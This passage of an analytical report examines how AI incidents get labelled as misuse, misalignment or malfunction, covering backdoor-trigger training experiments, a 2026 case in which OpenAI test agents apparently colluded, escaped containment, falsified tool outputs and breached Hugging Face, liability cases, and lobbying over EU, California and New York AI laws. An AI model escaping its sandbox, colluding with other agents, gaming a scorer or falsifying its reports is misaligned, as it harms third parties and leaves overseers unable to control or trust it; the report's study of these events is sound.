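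Another of their experiments is closer to a safety problem and needs no attacker. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating with an added instruction that asks for the cheating, so that the model won't cheat when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 such examples. With the instruction present, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with clean ones, the rate with the instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate with an ordinary instruction was 4.5%. A developer could create a trigger by accident while trying to make its model safer.

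An attacker and a careless developer could therefore produce the same kind of backdoor in the same way. Whether the result is misuse or misalignment would depend on why somebody chose the training data, and nobody can determine that from the finished weights.

The experiments show that a supplier can't clear a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone. It has to test the model trained on the full mixture, and even then it might never try the right name. The experiments used only two small language models and an image classifier, and the misaligned answers were only text, so they don't show that anyone could train a frontier agent to rob a hospital when it sees a project name. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the model never answered in German in any of the nine settings they tried, but a supplier would have to know what the trigger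 was before it could remove it. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates or tags that identify which model wrote each example, but they haven't tested this.

The law may also hold the wrong party responsible. Under the EU's one-third rule for fine-tuning, a supplier that trained a model on a few thousand poisoned examples and even a hundred thousand clean ones would have done far too little training to become the provider of the modified model. The supplier would keep its duties for the agent as a system, but the duties for the model would stay with the developer, who never saw the poisoned data.

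Investigators who had only the hospital's logs couldn't tell any of the four break-ins apart. If they also had the employee's instructions, they could identify the first two. The third and fourth would still look alike, because in both an innocent request led to a theft. To tell those two apart, they would need the supplier's complete training data, including the harmless part, and a record of who contributed it.

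## Incidents and court cases: how events were labelled

The hypothetical hospital break-in was hard to classify because the logs contained nothing about why it happened. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI carried out a real intrusion, and investigators could read much of the agents' written reasoning. People still disagreed about what to call the event, and the disagreement soon reached state investigators and a court.

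### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which more than 18 million developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar scale, was also involved. To measure the most these models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewers that it uses in its products.

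OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face. The table combines OpenAI's published accounts with a timeline from *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the company's disclosures.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
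|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents left notes for one another in a shared internal service, and some got online | An internal team noticed in late May but did not stop the activity |
| June 27 | A security monitor flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | The shared service failed, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Staff opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing |
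| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing; the tools that monitor models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI had not yet linked it to its own models |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert went off | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the link, and told Hugging Face and the public |
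| July 23–29 | One copy of a research model was still running on July 29 | OpenAI shut the research models down in stages |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In a short summary of the work under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

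The agents had little to gain from attacking Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the stolen information couldn't have improved their scores. Many of the agents were also working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

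### From a security incident to misalignment

OpenAI's staff first treated these events as a security problem. After the failure of July 4, they blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Those steps were a reasonable response to an intruder, but they didn't address why OpenAI's own agents were trying to get in. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. The leaders of the response had not understood the significance of the first one. If they had seen the event as misalignment, they would have had a reason to read the agents' reasoning before restarting the tests. The label may therefore have affected what happened to Hugging Face, as well as the later argument about blame.

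The first public account also treated the event mainly as a security matter. OpenAI (2026) published its announcement under "Security" on July 21 and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". The announcement mentioned alignment only briefly, among the things that needed strengthening. It also said the models broke in to obtain test solutions, whereas METR later concluded that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer.

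By August 26 the emphasis had changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and listed four patterns behind them: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also admitted that safeguards were missing and that staff had been slow to pass on early warnings. The technical report published the same day has separate chapters on lessons for security and for alignment.

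METR also calls the event a misalignment incident. Its evidence fits Google DeepMind's definition, which requires the AI to act knowingly, because agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. One reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then continued because of the goal.

The investigation was independent on a narrow question. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the agreed scope included the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the adequacy of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions.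 The report is therefore good evidence that the agents behaved in a misaligned way, but it provides almost no evidence about whether managers acted responsibly.

The OECD's incident monitor uses a third label, "malfunction". Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, attributes the attack to the system's malfunction during testing. The word suggests a defective product, for which the manufacturer would naturally be blamed. It describes the agents poorly, because they hacked very well and their training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts. It fits the failed containment better. The label carries little authority, because an AI system wrote the explanation and the OECD says that the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views.

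### Whether "misaligned" excuses management

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues objected to descriptions of the agents as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs don't reflect the intentions of an independent machine. OpenAI's managers chose the goals, the safeguards and the test environment, and decided to resume testing after an administrator-level compromise. The company received warnings and made decisions over 64 days, from the first sighting on May 26 to the last running copy on July 29. Nguyen and colleagues call such events "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it.

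The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport had made this argument more bluntly in July. He wrote that systems built for ExploitGym were supposed to get around network restrictions and hack servers, so no agent had gone "rogue" and OpenAI had simply been sloppy.

Newport's explanation is hard to accept because a flaw in the instructions for one hacking test can't explain behaviour that appeared earlier, in May, on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to the technical report, one agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break into the shared service to get online. Another needed a missing protein file and left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI also found that agents probed their environment increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced this behaviour.

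The main reason to keep the word "misaligned" for the Hugging Face incident is that the model was inclined to break out of its test environment. A perfectly secure environment would have protected Hugging Face in July, but the model would still have had that inclination, and somebody might later have used it in a less secure place. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. In July, the blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough as models improve, and that developers have to fix training, which nobody yet knows how to do.

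OpenAI's follow-up tests support both sides. ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results favour Nguyen and colleagues, who say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. But the tendency didn't disappear. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used.

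Both views can hold, because one concerns why the agents attacked and the other concerns who should have prevented it. An owner who knows that his dog bites is more to blame for leaving the gate open, and the fact that the dog did the biting is a weak defence. The agents' reasoning explains why they attacked Hugging Face, while the June alert and the decision to resume testing bear on whether OpenAI was careless. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they describe model outputs as simply the result of human decisions. Every engineered product results from human decisions, and engineers still need to know which part failed. Some agents read the same message board and refused to join, which suggests that the models' behaviour deserves study in its own right.

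They are right, though, that a company can use the word "misalignment" to spread responsibility more widely. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The label attributes the events to a problem for the whole industry rather than to one company's failure to act on a June alert.

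In its complaint, California uses the same facts against the company. It calls the events "loss-of-control incidents" and says that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive actions. The state argues that this knowledge made the attack foreseeable and the missing safeguards reckless. Under this argument, describing the models as misaligned strengthens the case against management.

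Other officials have mostly used the language of security and negligence. Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Fifteen states called the event a security breach. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and by the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. These are allegations and investigations, and none is a court finding on whether the label "misaligned" excuses a developer.

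### Released and internal models

The fifteen-state coalition said that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, which escaped from a test. The wording matters because many AI rules make a developer's duties depend on release.

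The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The usual reason for such an exclusion is that an unfinished product in a laboratory can't hurt the public, and paperwork would slow research. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers were thinking of planned trials, and OpenAI planned to keep its agents isolated. It is unclear whether a test becomes a real-world test if the agents break out of it.

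Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, gives this some support. It treats a company's own model as being on the market once the company builds it into a system it offers to others. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Some internal uses therefore seem to count as placing a model on the market.

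The recital fits some internal models much better than others. Andrš considers the question especially important for companies that use AI to develop AI. If an unreleased model writes much of the code for a company's next public product, a regulator could reasonably call the model essential to that product. The case is weaker for the OpenAI research model, which was a prototype taking a test. A regulator might instead argue that the model affected people's rights when it used the credentials of Hugging Face's users, but that would mean applying the Act because of an accident.

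The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the activity. The rules exclude research before release, but that exclusion is less likely to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public and accounted for about 5% of the activity. The same intrusion could therefore be reportable for GPT-5.6 Sol but exempt for the model that carried out most of it.

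California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Although transparency reports are due only on release, a large developer's safety framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, whether or not they have released the model. But loss of control qualifies as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts as a catastrophe only if it exceeds $1 billion. The events at Hugging Face caused no deaths or injuries and no damage on that scale.

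The breach might fall under one other part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts the outside investigators examined contained falsified tool outputs. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. So whether a breach of 41 servers counts as a reportable incident could depend on whether a scoring program is one of the developer's controls.

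New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, was better suited to this event before amendments moved it closer to California's law. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, possible safety incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. The event would have had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but no one had to be hurt.

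California's suit avoids most of these difficulties by relying on older laws. Public nuisance and unfair business practice claims depend on what the company did and what resulted, so the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI released anything. The boundary between released and internal models reflects a real difference in risk, because a public model has far more users and chances to cause harm. But developers remove safeguards during internal tests, so a research exemption applies when the model may be at its least restrained.

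### Model or system

In four earlier cases, a company or an authority had to decide whether a problem lay in a trained model or in the product around it.

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app built on a large language model. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two of the people behind it of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The case relied heavily on the app's system prompt, which the court found the defendants had written to get past the model's restraints. They said they had wanted to make a more lifelike companion, not pornography.

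The court attributed the problem to the prompt and so held the operators responsible. Neither the model's developer nor the users who had steered the conversations was on trial. The court's reasoning is sound if the same model refused such conversations without the prompt, which experts could test by running the model with and without it. The defendants appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai began hearing the case in January 2026, so the first court's view may not be final.

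Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, directed its 2023 order at a service, ChatGPT. In late March it told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Some of the authority's complaints, such as the lack of age checks, concerned the product. Others concerned the underlying model. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it, and objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

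OpenAI restored access to ChatGPT in Italy at the end of April after adding notices, an age check, and ways for people to object to the use of their data. These changes left the model's weights essentially unchanged. OpenAI said it couldn't yet correct false statements about a person inside the model, and offered to erase the information instead. The Garante welcomed these steps and continued its investigation. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company called disproportionate and said it would appeal. A regulator can switch off a service within days, but removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder, which gives both sides a reason to settle for changes to the system.

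The distinction between model and system was more clearly useful in the case of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Clearview collected billions of photographs from the internet and let customers, mainly police forces, search them for a face. The trained model turns a face into a set of numbers for comparison, but it can't identify anybody without the database of photographs. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions, the photographs, which create most of the threat to privacy, are part of the system.

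A court-approved 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois followed this distinction between the database and the algorithm. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies in the United States access to its database, but said it still intended to sell the algorithm alone for uses to which people had consented. The boundary suited the company and also separated the more dangerous database from the less dangerous algorithm.

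Clearview was less successful in arguing that its customers' role put it outside European privacy law. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, whose activities the law didn't cover. In October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on jurisdiction and sent the case back. A private company that supplies a foreign police force doesn't share that force's immunity, so Clearview remained answerable for its own part of the system.

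On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised on July 12 and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok too ready to echo users' extremist posts. The company published some of the instructions it blamed, including one telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct.

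The label had little effect on who was responsible, since xAI ran both the model and the bot, and by then X belonged to the same corporate group. It mattered more for the remedy. If the fault was in the instructions, xAI could delete them and keep the model in use, and other businesses using the model had no reason to worry. xAI had also just launched a new model, Grok 4, and would not have wanted customers to doubt its models.

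xAI's statement is probably accurate about what changed on the day, but it doesn't establish that the model played no part. Many chatbots have instructions to be blunt, and few respond by praising Hitler. How a model reacts to such an instruction depends on its training. Giving the published instructions to several companies' models, along with the same user posts, would have shown whether Grok was unusually susceptible. If it was, the update triggered the behaviour and the weights made it possible.

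European regulators have had little need to accept or reject xAI's description. In January 2026, after a separate scandal over sexualised images, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. That question concerns the platform as a whole, so X can't answer it by showing which component was at fault.

### User or product

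*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the line between a user's conduct and a product's defects. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son explicit instructions. They treat the chatbot as a defective product and hold OpenAI responsible for its design.

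In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It cited terms of service that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. It said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product in the way it was designed to work.

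In AI safety, "misuse" usually involves a hostile user, but in product liability law it is a defence that depends mainly on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. California courts generally expect manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, so a chair that collapses when someone stands on it may still be defective. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is foreseeable, particularly to a company that had trained the chatbot to respond to people at risk. The chatbot's repeated advice to seek help may show that the safeguards partly worked, but it also suggests that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

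The plea is OpenAI's position in the lawsuit and has no force unless a court accepts it. A court could also divide the fault, because California law lets juries reduce damages in proportion to a victim's own share of the fault. In a 2025 letter to OpenAI about the safety of its products for young people, the attorneys general of California and Delaware called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and did not treat the matter as a user's mistake. OpenAI was still facing several suits in November 2026 that link ChatGPT to suicides, delusions or violent crimes, according to Smalley, so the meaning of misuse matters well beyond one family's case.

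### How common such labelling is

These cases are well known partly because somebody disputed the label, so they are a poor sample of incidents in general. When a company accepts the blame and pays for the damage, journalists have little to report. Suppose companies choose a self-serving label in 10 of 100 incidents. If the press covers 8 of those 10 and only 2 of the other 90, then 80% of the reported cases will involve a self-serving label, although the rate across all incidents is 10%.

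Outsiders may also be unaware of most incidents inside AI companies. California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public can see how OpenAI described at most about a third of them. The undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, or the hardest for the company to explain.

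A better estimate would begin with a list of incidents not selected for fame or controversy. Reviewers could classify each one from the technical facts before seeing the company's label, and then compare the two. The OECD's monitor is a possible source for the list, but it draws on news coverage, so it would miss the same incidents that got little attention. Its AI-written explanations may also repeat whatever label the company gave to reporters.

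## Who asked for each boundary and who gained

News coverage is a poor guide to how often companies choose self-serving labels, because journalists mostly report the disputed ones. By comparing routine records such as bill drafts, lobbying disclosures and companies' safety reports, outsiders can sometimes work out who wanted a boundary and whether they got it.

### Inferring influence from records

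Almost any line between AI models favours somebody, so a company's gain is weak evidence that the company got the line drawn. A request followed by a matching change in the text is much stronger evidence. Suppose lobbying causes half of all changes to AI bills, and 60% of the lobbied changes and 40% of the others favour a large developer. Learning that a change favours a large developer then raises the probability that lobbying caused it from 50% to only 60%. Suppose also that half of the lobbied changes match a specific written request, compared with 5% of the others. If the two clues are independent, also finding a match raises the probability from 60% to about 94%.

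Even then, the change may be good, since legislators also accept requests that they find convincing. A party's claims about risk are easier to judge if we know whether it is arguing against its own interest, as Z.AI was when it backed stricter limits on open models. But some apparent sacrifices are small. A company that already publishes safety reports loses little from a law that requires them, and its competitors may lose more.

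### The European negotiations

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered AI systems but had no rules for general-purpose models. According to *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French open-source consultancy inno3, the European Parliament and the member states added the chapter on these models during negotiations in late 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous.

According to news reports from 2023, OpenAI told European officials in a 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Earlier drafts of the EU AI Act had included proposals to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not do so, though it gave developers of foundation models some separate duties. The change matched what OpenAI had asked for, and it shifted responsibility from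 the companies that train models towards those that choose how to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell models, later defended a similar view, that safety depends largely on the context in which a model is used, so the change may have had merit apart from OpenAI's interest in it.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating foundation models through codes of conduct, without sanctions at first. Mistral, a French start-up that published the weights of its early models, opposed strict rules for such models. One of its advisers was a former French digital minister. Many civil society groups wanted binding duties. The December agreement imposed binding duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with some relief for open-source models.

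The three governments therefore didn't get the self-regulation they had asked for, but European start-ups gained an exemption that suited them and a threshold probably above every model they had released. Mistral's lobbying may explain this, but so may an ordinary compromise between governments that wanted to protect national companies and a Parliament that wanted rules.

### California's two bills

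Meta, which published its models' weights, and OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, both opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so the dispute did not split developers by whether their weights were open. Start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments in July, the legislature made several of them in August, and the company then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's requests mostly concerned enforcement, so they are weak evidence of who shaped the definition of a covered model.

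After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener introduced the milder SB 53. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, reports that late amendments cut the bill's fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and dropped outside audits. Technology lobbyists had complained about the early drafts, but the paper couldn't establish who had requested which change. Wiener did not respond to its request for records, and legislative officials declined to release the correspondence, which state law allows them to withhold.

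Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. The law binds Anthropic, but the main duty it imposes is to publish and follow a safety framework, which the company had already done for years. New York's later law includes a finding that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The endorsement is some evidence that Anthropic thought the rules worthwhile, but they required the company to change little.

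### How New York's definition changed

The record is better for New York because its RAISE Act changed after the legislature had passed it. A governor there can negotiate amendments with lawmakers before signing a bill and have the legislature pass them afterwards. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Lapowsky, writing for the AI news site Transformer, both citing sources who had seen the document.

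The table compares the version that passed with the one Hochul signed in March 2026. Its sources are the New York State Senate's texts of the original bill and of the amendment, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 | Main effect |
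|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations | Covers cheaper training runs |
| Distilled models | Covered if made from a frontier model for over $5 million | No separate rule | Releases most distilled models |
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Releases well-funded companies with few sales |
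| Unreasonably risky models | Release prohibited | No prohibition | Frees large developers |
| Annual outside audit | Required | Not required | Frees large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Cuts penalties by 90% |
| Registration and fees | None | Required for large developers | Adds a burden |

Removing the $100 million cost floor extended the law to more models. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the original law would have exempted models trained with between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price halved, it would have exempted models up to almost 2.9 × 10^26. Developers that train efficiently lost this exemption, although those with modest revenue now have only the lighter duties.

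Dropping the rule on distilled models benefited companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models partly on the outputs of larger ones. Lapowsky's sources said the legislature had included the rule to keep such companies subject to New York's law. American technology companies had no obvious reason to ask for a change that helped a Chinese competitor, though some of them also gained because they distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A simpler explanation for the change is that the governor was copying California's law, which had no such rule.

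The RAISE Act's new revenue test for large developers suits the people who campaigned against the bill much better than the original spending test. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Safe Superintelligence as a company that the spending test would probably have covered and a revenue test would not. That company's investors include Andreessen Horowitz, which backed a group that lobbied against the bill, and SV Angel, whose founder, Ron Conway, also opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway had a reason to want the change, but nobody has published a document in which either asked for a revenue test.

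State records show that the American Innovators Network, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. In the advertisements that Transformer describes, the group warned of lost jobs and damage to start-ups but did not discuss how to define a frontier model. A separate political fund, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It attacked Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors, who was running for Congress.

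The closest example of a request followed by a matching change comes from Tech:NYC, the city's technology industry group. Dayen notes in *The American Prospect* that one of its representatives had told the *New York Times* that the group wanted the act to resemble California's law more closely. Hochul's version did. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said instead that Tech:NYC preferred some of the original wording and that the governor went further than the group had asked. Both accounts may be right, since Tech:NYC could have wanted the two laws to be more alike without wanting one to replace the other. When Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards less "patchwork policy".

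Both sides raised money for Hochul's campaign. Bores co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000, and Conway and Tech:NYC held their own fundraisers. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. Donations alone can't explain why one side did better, but the bill's other sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, told the Public Press he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He also said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

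Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That could justify clearer definitions and a more detailed list of what a framework must contain, but it doesn't explain why she wanted to remove the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models or cut the penalties by 90%. A wish for consistent state laws explains more of the changes, and many companies shared that wish.

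California requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Gounardes's spokesperson told the Public Press that New York's original bill required a report of every such theft because the senator wanted to close that gap. The amendment added California's condition. An early report would be valuable because the damage from a theft may come months later.

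Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also gave the Public Press a grant for its reporting. The center's donors include foundations that want to reduce risks from advanced AI. This funding is a reason for caution about what the two outlets emphasize, including the Public Press's claim that the two states' laws are nearly indistinguishable in effect. Cooley, whose clients include technology companies, lists several differences, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its regulator's power to make new rules. The spending figures and the changes to the text come from public records, so they depend much less on who paid for the reporting.

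### When companies classify their own models

A developer can also decide for itself which side of a boundary its model is on. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. OpenAI had reportedly used the same label for GPT-4.5 in February but published a system card for that model, so even in its own practice the label didn't determine whether a model got one.

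*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that, after researchers criticised the decision, OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with a model. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 was not more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model it released the same week. This is a fair reply if "frontier" means the most capable models. But OpenAI still advertised GPT-4.1 as a large improvement. In OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

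A system card also describes how a model behaves, and a model that isn't the most capable can still behave worse than its predecessors. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, lower than both o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people. Customers who had built products on GPT-4.1 in April would have wanted both scores, whether or not the model was at the frontier.

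No law required a system card in 2025, so OpenAI could define "frontier" however it liked. California's SB 53 has since limited that freedom by tying its reporting duties to a model's training compute. But the law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which contain boundaries the companies wrote.

A dispute over the boundary between misuse and misalignment began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had taken precautions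 against misuse, such as monitoring accounts and restricting some hacking help to vetted users, but the two sides disagreed about whether it also needed to guard against harmful behavior by the model itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it was meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

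The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests long, branching attacks. But OpenAI also reported that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw it find new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

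The company also handled uncertainty differently on each side of its boundary. It couldn't prove that the model had High cyber capability, but it applied the misuse safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of firm evidence as a reason not to require the misalignment safeguards. The same caution about autonomy would have required safeguards that the company admitted were not ready. Its monitoring of internal use, for example, worked only after the fact and could not prevent harm.

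This is stronger evidence of self-interest than the label on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the same document that announced a model affected by it. It doesn't prove a violation, since a drafting mistake is possible. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI, but all developers would have learned from a finding against the company how literally to take their own frameworks. Developers may also respond to disputes like this by making fewer precise promises.

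Companies sometimes resolve uncertainty against their own interest. When a model refuses a question in a test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success, so that refusals can't hide the model's knowledge. GPT-5.3-Codex refused about 8% of the questions on one biology test, and OpenAI counted all of those refusals as successes. This rule makes a model more likely to cross a threshold that brings extra duties. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, discusses the same rule in OpenAI's later report on GPT-6 Astra. The paper points out that the rule is a judgment about which error to prefer, though OpenAI's report presents it like any other technical method. It proposes that the EU keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgments, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

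### Open-washing and its rewards

Developers have another reason to care about labels when a law rewards openness. "Open-washing" means marketing a model as open source while withholding important parts of it or restricting its use. A company that does this can attract programmers, improve its reputation and perhaps qualify for a legal exemption, without giving competitors everything they need to copy its work.

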